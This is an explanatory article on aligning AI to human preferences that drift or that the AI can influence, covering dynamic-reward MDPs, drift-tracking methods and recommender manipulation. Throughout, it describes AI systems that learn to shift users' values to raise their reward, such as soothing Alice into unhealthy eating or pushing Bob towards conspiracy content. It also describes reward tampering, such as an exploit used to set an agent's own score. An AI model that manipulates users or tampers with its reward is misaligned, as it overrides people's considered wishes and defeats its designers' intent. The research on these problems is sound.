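# Aligning AI to reward functions that change over time or that the AI can influence

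## Why is a fixed reward function a poor target when people change?

AI alignment tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. In most methods now in use, developers collect people's judgements and turn them into a reward function, a rule that scores each step of a system's behaviour to represent how good a person judges it. They then train the system to earn the highest total score it can. This approach suits people whose wants stay the same after they give their judgements, but people change their minds, and the system's own behaviour may be part of the reason.

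*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily, including by refusing any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard all of that and order fast food. Refusing would override an adult's choice about her own food, but complying would disregard the instruction she gave for exactly this situation. More data about Alice would not obviously help, because the assistant already knows what she wanted both times.

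### How a reward function steers a system

The standard formal model of such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function R. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward, which is the expected sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t, where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action taken there.

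Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. At every step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If an episode lasts ten steps and the goal area starts empty, a policy that gets a diamond in on the fourth step collects 1 on that step and each of the remaining six, for a total of 7. A policy that takes until the eighth step collects 3, and one that pushes in a rock together with the diamond collects nothing. Anyone can check the count, and it doesn't change from one day to the next.

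Nobody can count up the goodness of an answer or a dinner suggestion in this way, so developers learn the reward function from people instead. For language models, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. First, people pick the better response from each of many pairs, and developers fit a reward model, a learned reward function, to those choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this fitting normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training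 adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the system's policy so that its outputs score highly on the reward model. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the reward model as a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the preferences. The survey also notes that comparisons determine only differences in reward, so they cannot show whether a person likes or hates both options.

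The score r doesn't depend on when a comparison was made. Suppose Alice picks the salad over the burger in 80% of comparisons in January and in 20% of them in June, and the developers pool equal numbers from the two months. The best-fitting scores for salad and burger are then equal, so the reward model describes someone with no preference between them, which wasn't true of Alice in either month. Carroll and colleagues call the assumption that one reward function describes the person throughout the static-preference assumption. Developers rarely state it, but they make it when they choose an ordinary MDP, which has only one reward function R.

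### Preferences that drift and preferences that the system moves

The assumption that a person's reward function stays fixed can fail even if the AI system has no effect on anybody. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of research on how preferences shift. Adolescents weigh novelty and social approval heavily, while older adults put more weight on emotionally valuable relationships. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they judge risk. People plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it is close. After making a choice, people often value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Preference change that the AI system did not cause is called preference drift.

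Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people changed their answers to a moral question on which they might be expected to hold firm views. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and described each patient by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcoholic drinks per day. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of features and patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. Simple models trained on the answers had error rates 5 to 16% higher for unstable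 participants than for stable ones.

The sessions spanned two weeks at most, so much of this change is probably wavering and fatigue. Keswani and colleagues find signs of more than one process. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, while the answers of others look closer to random. They want an aligned system to follow the first kind of change if it reflects a considered judgement and to ignore tiredness, but a record of choices alone is not enough to tell the two apart. Attrition also matters, since 1,410 people took part and the results cover fewer than a third of them.

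When a person's preferences change, the system's target goes out of date. A developer can address this by asking again, but that doesn't settle whether the system should follow the earlier preference or the later one. Alice's first instruction was about her later requests, so asking what she wants today answers a different question from the one she settled earlier. Keswani and colleagues list the options as the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or perhaps an average. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the older problem of combining different people's preferences, with the complication that the system can affect who the later "voters" turn out to be.

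That complication is the other way the assumption fails. In a second version of the story, developers have trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produces higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. The policy that maximises satisfaction therefore ignores her original wish and supports an unhealthy eating routine. Alice ends up content and endorses what happened, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

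An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary training leads there. Alice rates each day from 0 to 10 for thirty days. An assistant that keeps up the encouragement earns a steady 6 a day, or 180 in total. An assistant that soothes her earns only 4 a day for the first five days, while she still has misgivings, then 9 a day for the remaining twenty-five, or 245 in total. A training process that compares totals favours the second assistant. This requires no concept of persuasion and no plan to deceive, because the process treats Alice's attitude as one more feature of the environment that actions can alter. All her ratings are sincere, so checking whether the reward model matches her stated satisfaction would reveal no problem.

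Frequent measurement protects less against the assistant's influence than against drift. If the assistant has already changed Alice, developers who question her again will collect her changed views and train on them.

Drift is change in a person's evaluations that would have happened even if the system had done nothing, and influence is change that would not have. The two are hard to separate in practice. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) stress in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour and preferences affect each other, so someone who orders burgers through an assistant every week may grow fonder of burgers even if the assistant never tries to persuade them. Influence is also not inherently bad. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the user may be the main point of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

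### What counts as a change of preference

Alice might ask for fast food for several reasons. A doctor may have told her that a worrying test result was a mistake, so her belief has changed but she still wants to be healthy. She may be very hungry, or only a burger place may still be open. Or she may have stopped caring much about her health. Only the last is plainly a change of preference, but the assistant receives the same request in every case.

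According to Carroll and colleagues, most current reward learning methods do not separate preferences from moods, appetites, mistaken beliefs and lapses of judgement. Such a method might infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an action. They still find it strange to say that someone who declines a second breakfast has a new reward function, and would prefer to model factors like appetite separately where possible. Franklin and colleagues deliberately define a preference broadly, as any conscious or automatic mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, including emotions and habits.

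A developer should handle these kinds of change differently. Restaurant opening hours belong in the description of the world, and an ordinary MDP can handle them. If the user has a false belief, the system should provide correct information, and a system that raises its ratings by planting a false belief has deceived the user. If what Alice cares about really changes, the developer will find it hard to avoid the question of whose judgement to satisfy.

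Carroll and colleagues doubt that a deeper, stable reward function lies beneath all this variation, and argue that developers couldn't find it even if it did. Finding it would require either a learning method that could infer a person's true values from biased and inconsistent feedback, or feedback given in an ideally informed and calm condition that nobody attains. Franklin and colleagues cite a related formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, showing that an observer cannot infer both what an agent prefers and how rational it is without adding normative assumptions.

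A more technical objection is that one fixed function would suffice if it took Alice's current cognitive state as an input. It could assign a high value to salad while she cares about her health and to burgers once she does not. This is mathematically valid, but the most natural reading of such a function is that it evaluates each day by Alice's standards on that day, which is the rule under which the soothing assistant won by 245 to 180. If the function can evaluate Tuesday's dinner by another day's standards, somebody still has to choose the day, which was the original question. Carroll and colleagues built a separate formalism, the dynamic-reward MDP, to keep that choice explicit.

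Influencing a person also differs from interfering with the system that delivers the reward. Everitt and colleagues call the latter reward tampering, in which an agent alters the program that computes its reward, the feedback that trains that program, or the information that goes into it. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. In Alice's case, the software and the records stay intact and her ratings report what she thinks, so securing the server would not help her.

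Researchers differ on whether influencing people counts as reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". They say that if this is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, such algorithms already tamper with their reward process. Influencing people is then one form of tampering, but it still helps to distinguish it from other forms because the defences against them have little in common.

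### Where the worry came from

That hypothesis goes back to *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the paper with the Alice example. Russell considers social media algorithms designed to select content that maximises clicks. He argues that such an algorithm can get more clicks by making users more predictable than by learning what they like and showing them that, since it can show predictable users items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and he names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

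The argument holds only if what people see changes what they later click on, the change makes their clicks easier to win, and the algorithm can detect this delayed gain during training. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that making a person more predictable is difficult, and that any gain from it would probably be undetectable amid random noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. A recommender can also make later clicks more likely by introducing someone to a new channel, which gives them information without changing their preferences.

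A commenter on the post, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a side effect. Users would see much the same feed under either explanation. The explanations differ on whether training would still have selected the same algorithm if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people are. reallyeli guessed that it would, because such content gets more clicks in the short term anyway. The difference may matter little to users, but it matters to designers because a fix for one mechanism might not work on the other.

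Ashton and Franklin (2022) named Russell's passage as the origin of their AI safety workshop paper on preference manipulation. In the same year, Franklin and colleagues called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people prefer, drawing on psychology, economics, philosophy, law and computer science. They also criticised Russell's own proposal that a machine's objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, writing that any such attempt is futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. They wanted the field to distinguish permissible change from manipulation, partly by considering the preferences people hold about their own preferences.

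In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, argued that recommender systems trained to optimise over a long horizon have direct incentives to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They argued that designers should estimate those shifts before deployment.

By 2026 the concern had spread from recommenders to personal assistants that remember their users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models populations in which each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of that person's values and pulls the person towards it. In the simulations, an assistant that holds strongly to an old estimate can keep its user from adapting when social conditions change. The user may still trust the assistant, because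 the simulations base trust on how closely the two agree, even when neither has adapted to the new conditions.

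## How can a system keep up with preferences that drift on their own?

Suppose Alice's tastes change without any influence from the assistant. Most research on this case assumes that the assistant should satisfy her current preferences, so the only remaining problem is to estimate them from a record that mostly describes her past preferences.

### Why old comparisons mislead

A static reward model cannot represent when a choice was made. If Alice chose salads earlier and burgers later, the model can only treat the contradiction as random error in her choices. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) argues that current training methods in general treat preference changes in a dataset as label noise.

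Drift does more damage than ordinary noise because outdated comparisons all err in the same direction, towards the old preference, so more data doesn't average them out as it does random mistakes. If Alice changed her mind last month after two years of steady choices, a model that assumes fixed preferences will fit her old preference with high confidence.

Keswani and colleagues saw models become outdated in this way within two weeks. They trained a model on each participant's answers from one session of the kidney study and tested it on the later sessions. For three of the four training sessions, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training among the 153 participants with the least stable answers and decision rules. It rose less for everyone else, so a model that is still accurate for one person may already be outdated for another.

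### Giving recent comparisons more weight

The simplest remedy is to give older comparisons less weight. Son and colleagues did this in non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), an early method for language models, first circulated in 2024. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. These probabilities imply a reward for response a to prompt x of τ log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)), plus a term that cancels out in comparisons. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference copy, and τ sets how closely training keeps the two together.

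NS-DPO adds time to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a judge at time t prefers response a to response b for prompt x becomes σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns a reward gap of 1 into a 73% chance. NS-DPO estimates only the reward at the present time T, and multiplies the loss on each earlier comparison by γ^(T − t − 1), where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from step T − 1, keep their full weight. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

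With monthly steps and a discount of 0.9, a comparison one year older than the newest has a weight of 0.9¹², or about 0.28. Suppose Alice chose salad over a burger 80% of the time for two years and then switched to 20%, answering equally often throughout. Without a discount, it takes two more years of answers for the scores for salad and burger to become equal. With a discount of 0.9, the burger moves ahead after seven months, and with a discount of 0.5, after little more than one month.

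Responding faster leaves less data to estimate from. If developers collect 1,000 comparisons a month over a long period, the weights at 0.9 add up to 10,000 full comparisons with an average age of nine months. At 0.5 they add up to 2,000 with an average age of one month, and the random error in the estimate is about two and a half times as large. If Alice answers only five questions a month, her answers from a few hungry evenings could look like a change in her attitude to food at 0.5.

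Son and colleagues also prove a bound on NS-DPO's regret, the gap in expected reward between the trained policy and the best policy for current preferences. The proof covers a simplified class of policies that score responses by a weighted sum of d fixed features. It assumes some data from each of T time steps and a known limit B on how far the true weights move in total. With a discount of 1 − √(B/(dT)), the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2), which requires only four times as much. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, B grows with the number of time steps and the bound no longer falls towards zero.

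The experiments used simulated drift and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023. Son and colleagues measured how often the trained model's implicit reward correctly ranked the two responses in a new pair. In one test, they used survey answers on global issues to shift preferences over 100 time steps from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt barely changed ordinary DPO's accuracy.

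A second test switched abruptly from one automatic judge to another. NS-DPO matched DPO when the judges disagreed on at most 70% of the training pairs. Its lead over DPO reached about 20 percentage points when the judges disagreed on nearly all pairs and the switch came late, because most of the data then reflected the old judge's preferences. In a third test, the labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO led by over 10 points.

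These results show that discounting helps when drift is strong and the data are reliably dated. It is less clear whether a developer could choose the right discount in practice, because Son and colleagues calculated γ for the helpfulness and safety data from the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. The exact value may not matter much, since accuracy in a small synthetic problem stayed above 80% for every discount between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window, which drops all data older than a cut-off, was more sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

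### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting old evidence reduces its weight at the same rate for every preference. Someone who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate, but a uniform discount makes the system relearn both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tries to make the forgetting selective.

The system chooses one of several candidate responses for a user and then receives a rating for that response alone, so it has to balance choosing the response with the highest predicted rating against trying others it has less data on. Standard methods keep a matrix that records how much evidence they have about each combination of user and response features, and they slightly favour uncertain options to gather data on them. The uncertainty in this matrix can only shrink, so if a well-studied preference reverses,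 the system will have almost stopped exploring the responses whose predicted ratings are now wrong.

PEARL restores uncertainty when its prediction error for a user exceeds that user's running average. It adds uncertainty along the features of the response it mispredicted, in proportion to the squared error, and leaves its confidence in other directions unchanged. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if about 5 of 128 feature dimensions change, uniform discounting across all dimensions has to add roughly 25 times as much uncertainty to achieve the same recovery.

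Researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models, and simulated drift by inverting some users' ratings after the initial training. With three quarters of users inverted, a model that never updated scored 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.537 for random choice. With half inverted, PEARL scored 0.04 higher than a version that updated but never explored, and 0.03 to 0.10 higher than sliding windows and uniform discounts. With no drift, PEARL did about as well as the version without exploration.

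However, the simulation doesn't match the motivating example well. An inverted user now dislikes everything they used to like, including accuracy, but the argument for selective forgetting assumes that most preferences stay the same. The comparison suggests that PEARL can recover from a sudden reversal, but it doesn't show how well PEARL separates one changed taste from many unchanged ones in real people.

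Other methods avoid retraining the language model. *Drift* (2025) estimates how much a user cares about various attributes of a response and steers the model as it generates text, so developers can update it by adding new examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current reward function from a few recent choices in its input. Choices alone do not determine that function, but the paper argues that they can when combined with how long the person took to choose. Both approaches can respond quickly, but a passing mood distorts small sets of recent examples the most.

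### Retraining on fresh judgements

A simpler and common remedy is to collect new comparisons every so often, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy on it again. Many developers already do this to address a different problem. A policy learns to exploit errors in a fixed reward model and earns high scores for responses people don't like. New judgements of the policy's latest responses can correct those errors.

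*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of this process with small language models. A larger reward model stood in for the human judges and labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The policies' scores from this larger model rose, but for most versions of the process the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample, although it took more compute every round.

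The simulated judge's preferences stayed fixed, so the experiment does not test drift, and its main recommendation, to pool every comparison, could backfire when preferences change. Pooling is sensible when all the comparisons describe the same preferences. When preferences have moved, the pool contains the contradictions that mislead a static model, and developers would need to discount or discard part of it. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the policy from its original version each round was more robust than continuing from the last one, which often failed to recover from early mistakes. This finding probably applies better to drift, since a restart should also make it easier to drop behaviour that suited an old preference.

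Retraining leaves the system out of date between rounds, and frequent rounds are expensive. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls full retraining impractical when a new regulation, a shift in cultural norms or a newly discovered failure requires a targeted correction. It describes an alternative that trains on current preferences while penalising departures from earlier, validated behaviour. *LifeAlign* (2025) takes this approach and consolidates what the model learned in earlier stages so that new training does not erase it. But this approach needs a way to distinguish lessons worth keeping from preferences people have abandoned. If the penalty is too strong, the system will still lag behind current preferences after the update.

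### Drift across a whole population

The methods described so far follow one person or one pool of judges. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, try to keep up with a changing society. Each person's values are represented by 60 numbers, 40 for society-wide matters and 20 for local ones. A moving point in the same space represents the values that would serve people best under current conditions. At every step, each person's values change a little at random and also move a little towards their neighbours' average, the currently best values, and the assistant's estimate of that person's values. The assistant in turn moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the person's present values.

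Tomašev and colleagues call α, the strength of the assistant's pull on users' values, "alignment strength". The name is easy to misread, because α measures how strongly the assistant influences users, not how well it serves them. The simulations also mix drift with influence, since users' values change through chance, neighbours and learning as well as the assistant's pull.

The model has an exact solution if the world moves at constant speed and neighbours and random changes are left out. People end up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind the world, where w is the rate at which they learn from it. With the default values of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant exerted no pull. Strengthening the pull by raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40. A strong pull therefore does less harm if the assistant's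 picture of its user is up to date. In simulations of sudden shocks, recovery times also climb sharply when α exceeds 0.25 and λ is below 0.1.

Social ties can help or hurt. When individuals' values fluctuate a lot at random, averaging with neighbours cancels some of the noise, so the population's values track the world more closely. But when groups live under different conditions, strong ties pull them all to one average. Two groups whose best values are +1 and −1 both end up at 0, which suits neither. The assistants do not cause this loss, because the calculation holds conditions constant and each assistant's estimate eventually matches its user's values. In an extension of the model, however, values that a developer builds into every assistant also draw the groups together, even if social ties are weak.

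Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that influence a user less and update their estimate of the user's values faster when those values lag behind changes in the world. In their simulation of a shock, this lets the user adapt. The faster updating matters because an assistant with an outdated estimate later pulls the user back toward their old values. But the rule requires the assistant to know which values would serve the user best, and a real assistant would have to rely on a proxy. The model also assumes that the world always changes in ways people should follow. The researchers acknowledge that keeping older values could protect people if the change were harmful, such as an erosion of human rights. They chose the parameters instead of fitting them to data, so the results show how such a system could behave but not how large the effects would be.

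### Drift and influence leave the same record

All the tracking methods take people's choices or ratings as evidence of what they want now, so a method that tracks drift better will also adopt changes caused by the system sooner. If the assistant soothes Alice until she stops caring about her health, her new ratings contradict her old ones just as they would if she had changed by herself. NS-DPO would discount the old ratings, PEARL would detect a run of surprising errors and relearn her tastes, and a retrained reward model would reflect her new contentment.

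Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people why their preferences changed, which could help developers distinguish reflection from fatigue. Asking would help less with detecting influence, because even if the assistant had influenced Alice, she could sincerely explain that she used to worry too much. To distinguish influence from drift, developers would need to estimate how her preferences would have developed if the assistant had done nothing, and ratings from the assistant's own users do not provide that estimate.

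## How can a reward function that the AI can influence be described formally?

To separate influence from drift, a model has to represent how a person's evaluations change and how the system's actions affect that change. An ordinary MDP can't do this because it has a single, fixed reward function. In the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2024, the person's reward function can change from step to step.

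### The parts of the model

A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S, the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person can be in, with θ standing for any one of them.
- A, the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), a transition function that gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a family of reward functions with one member for each θ.

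Suppose Alice's assistant sends her a reassuring message about her health. This may make her more likely to have a burger for dinner, which changes s, and calmer about her diet, which changes θ. The transition function also covers drift, since θ can change while the system does nothing.

Each reward function evaluates every possible step, including those where the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, the reward function Alice has while she worries about her health also scores the later evenings when she contentedly eats fast food, and the one she has later also scores the earlier evenings when she ate salad. Every step therefore has as many scores as there are cognitive states, and the definition of a DR-MDP doesn't specify which of them the system should maximise. If Θ has only one member, each step has a single score and the model is an ordinary MDP.

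Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be the reward function that the best available reward learning method would produce if developers applied it to the person in cognitive state θ. Developers still have to decide what belongs in θ and what belongs in s. They could include Alice's beliefs about her test results in s, so that correcting a mistake no longer counts as changing her reward function. But the system might then earn more reward by giving her false beliefs. Developers could prevent this by scoring each step as she would judge it if her beliefs were correct, but they would again be deciding which evaluation counts.

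Θ can also be a continuous range. One example in the paper uses Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. A robot helps a human who wants a high score but also likes some tasks more than others. θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the human gets a bonus of θ for each onion delivered and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes the human enjoy it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. If θ starts at 0, delivering three onions in a row raises it to 0.875. The robot can cause this without persuasion by blocking the plates, because the human still wants points and delivers onions instead.

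### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's main example has two cognitive states. Bob starts with his natural views, and at each step the AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy content. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him the content and has his natural views if it did nothing. The outside world has a single state, so a step's score depends only on the action and on which version of Bob evaluates it.

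| Who evaluates the step | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected sum of R_θ over all steps. The sum uses the same θ at every step, even if Bob's actual cognitive state changes.

Suppose the system acts for ten steps and shows conspiracy content at k of them. Natural Bob's total reward is 10(10 − k) − 100k, or 100 − 110k. This is highest when k is 0, so the best policy for natural Bob is never to show the content, even if he somehow becomes a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob's total reward is 100k − 100(10 − k), or 200k − 1,000. This is highest when k is 10, so the best policy for influenced Bob is to show the content at every step, including the first, when Bob still hates it.

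No policy is best for both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. Reward functions can differ without causing this ambiguity. If influenced Bob gave both actions −100, all policies would be equally good by his standards, so never influencing him would be optimal for both Bobs.

The example therefore depends on its numbers, which Carroll and colleagues defend as answers Bob might plausibly give if a developer asked him, in each cognitive state, to value each step. Someone with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists may object most to a system that keeps showing him conspiracy content after he has become one.

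A critic might say that if natural Bob truly dreads this outcome, his −100 is too small and should grow with the number of steps, so that no amount of later enjoyment can outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues answer that this would let natural Bob set his score in response to influenced Bob's. Influenced Bob could then raise his own score, and the escalation would never end. The dispute matters for any rule that adds up scores from different cognitive states, as the comparison of 245 with 180 did for Alice, but it doesn't affect normative ambiguity, because multiplying all of one Bob's scores by a thousand doesn't change which policy is best for him.

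### Influence relative to doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the system's policy with an inaction policy, which takes a "no-operation" action at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states the person could go through under the inaction policy. It is a distribution because change can be partly random. A policy influences the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution.

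An objective is a rule that gives a total score to a whole course of events. It creates an influence incentive if all its optimal policies influence the person's reward function. In Bob's natural reward evolution, he keeps his natural views throughout. An objective that scores every step by natural Bob's standards creates no influence incentive, because its optimal policy is inaction, but one that uses influenced Bob's standards does.

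Preventing a change also counts as influence. If Alice would have lost interest in healthy food on her own and the assistant keeps her motivated, it has influenced her, even though her preferences stay the same.

An objective can create an influence incentive even if the system gains nothing from changing people. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to change people's reward functions, the objective creates an influence incentive, because a system that succeeds at it will change those functions. Under definitions based on cause and effect, this influence would count as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they doubt that side effects on people are reliably harmless.

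In another respect, the definition is narrow because it requires every optimal policy to influence the person. If two policies tie for the best score and only one influences the person, there is no influence incentive under this definition, but training could still produce the policy that influences them.

The definition also ignores the size of an effect, so a tiny change in the probability of one cognitive state counts as influence just as a conversion does. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring the degree of influence by calculating, at each step, how far the person's preferences under the system's policy diverge from those under a reference policy, using a standard distance between probability distributions. They limit both the total divergence over the whole period and the shift in any single step. This could separate a slight nudge from a rapid conversion, but someone has to choose the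 limits, and small harmful changes can stay within them.

### Adding the cognitive state to the world state

Designers could turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP by using one reward function that takes θ as an input. They would still have to choose whose standards apply, as with Alice, and in Bob's case they would face that choice even within a single step.

When the system first shows Bob conspiracy content, he has his natural views before the step and is a conspiracy theorist after it. He would evaluate the step at −100 with his natural views and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist, but the reward function has to return one number. The usual choice is to evaluate each step by the views the person holds when the system acts, which gives −100 here and 100 at each later step where the system shows the content. Carroll and colleagues point out that this arbitrarily ignores the person's cognitive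 state at the end of the step.

They also prove that designers who have chosen an objective can always convert the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Each state in the new MDP contains the entire history so far, and every reward is zero except the last, which equals the objective's score for the whole history. Because the conversion needs the objective to define this last reward, it cannot help designers choose one.

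### The same numbers with a different story

Most readers will feel that natural Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues use a second story to argue against the idea that a general rule could pick the right evaluator from the structure of the problem, for instance by always trusting the cognitive state that occurs without the system.

Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it. Her rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "influenced".

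Here, many people would side with energised Diana, whose wishes seem closer to what she wants for her life. Suppose they are right about her and right that natural Bob should decide in his case. Any rule that uses only the payoffs and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so it will either leave Diana on the couch or turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A designer can write a separate objective for each case, but a general-purpose assistant or a social media feed will encounter far too many situations for that.

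The argument depends on the intuition about Diana. She may have good reasons to want to be left alone, and nudging her anyway could be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate inaction in this example as roughly acceptable and nudging as hard to assess. On that view, a rule that favours inaction would do tolerably well in both cases. The argument is more convincing if inaction is more harmful, as it might be for someone who resists treatment for an addiction but would later be grateful for it.

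A second objection is that the two descriptions leave out what matters, which is how each person changed. Bob comes to his new views through misleading content, while Diana gets her energy from exercise. If the model recorded this, the cases would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument relies partly on incomplete descriptions, but they think it is very hard in practice to include everything morally relevant and to get people to express it as rewards. This seems right as a warning about current reward learning, which produces little more than payoffs, but it doesn't show that a richer description would fail. A designer who adds the missing facts still has to decide which ways of changing a person are acceptable, and the payoffs don't contain that judgement.

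### What the model assumes

The DR-MDP assumes that the designer knows the person's possible reward functions and how they change. In practice, developers would have to learn both. Carroll and colleagues sketch an approach in which developers would group people who are in the same cognitive state, learn one reward function from each group, and estimate the transitions between states from records of how people changed. This works only if cognitive states are observable, the data cover all of them, and people in the same state evaluate things and change in the same way.

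Ordinary usage data would also leave gaps, because ratings given during use show what people think of a step at the time, not what they would have thought in another frame of mind. Keswani and colleagues see a similar limit on existing remedies for unstable preferences, which apply only if developers know what kind of process is changing the preferences.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because if choosing the evaluator is hard even with complete knowledge of Bob, the difficulty can't come from ignorance about him. They defend their simple examples similarly, since a single small case is enough to show that an objective can fail. Both replies work for a paper about what can go wrong, but a developer who wants to calculate a policy for real users still needs the knowledge that the paper assumes.

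The inaction baseline has a different problem, because for many products it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. A social media feed, for example, has to show something. Researchers who study whether algorithms amplify certain content have compared them with a feed in reverse chronological order, another recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

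The choice of baseline can change whether a system counts as influencing someone. Suppose Bob's feed already contains conspiracy content and a new system filters it out. Compared with the old feed, the filter influences Bob, but compared with having no feed, it may keep him as he would have been anyway. Bob's natural evolution is also not necessarily good, since friends, advertisers and other AI systems still influence him when this system does nothing.

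Carroll and colleagues reply that the baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis, that earlier studies have approximated it, and that designers should be especially cautious wherever it is hard to define. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. That fits the system's purpose better than a comparison with no teaching. But a human tutor also changes pupils, so choosing this baseline means accepting that influence as normal.

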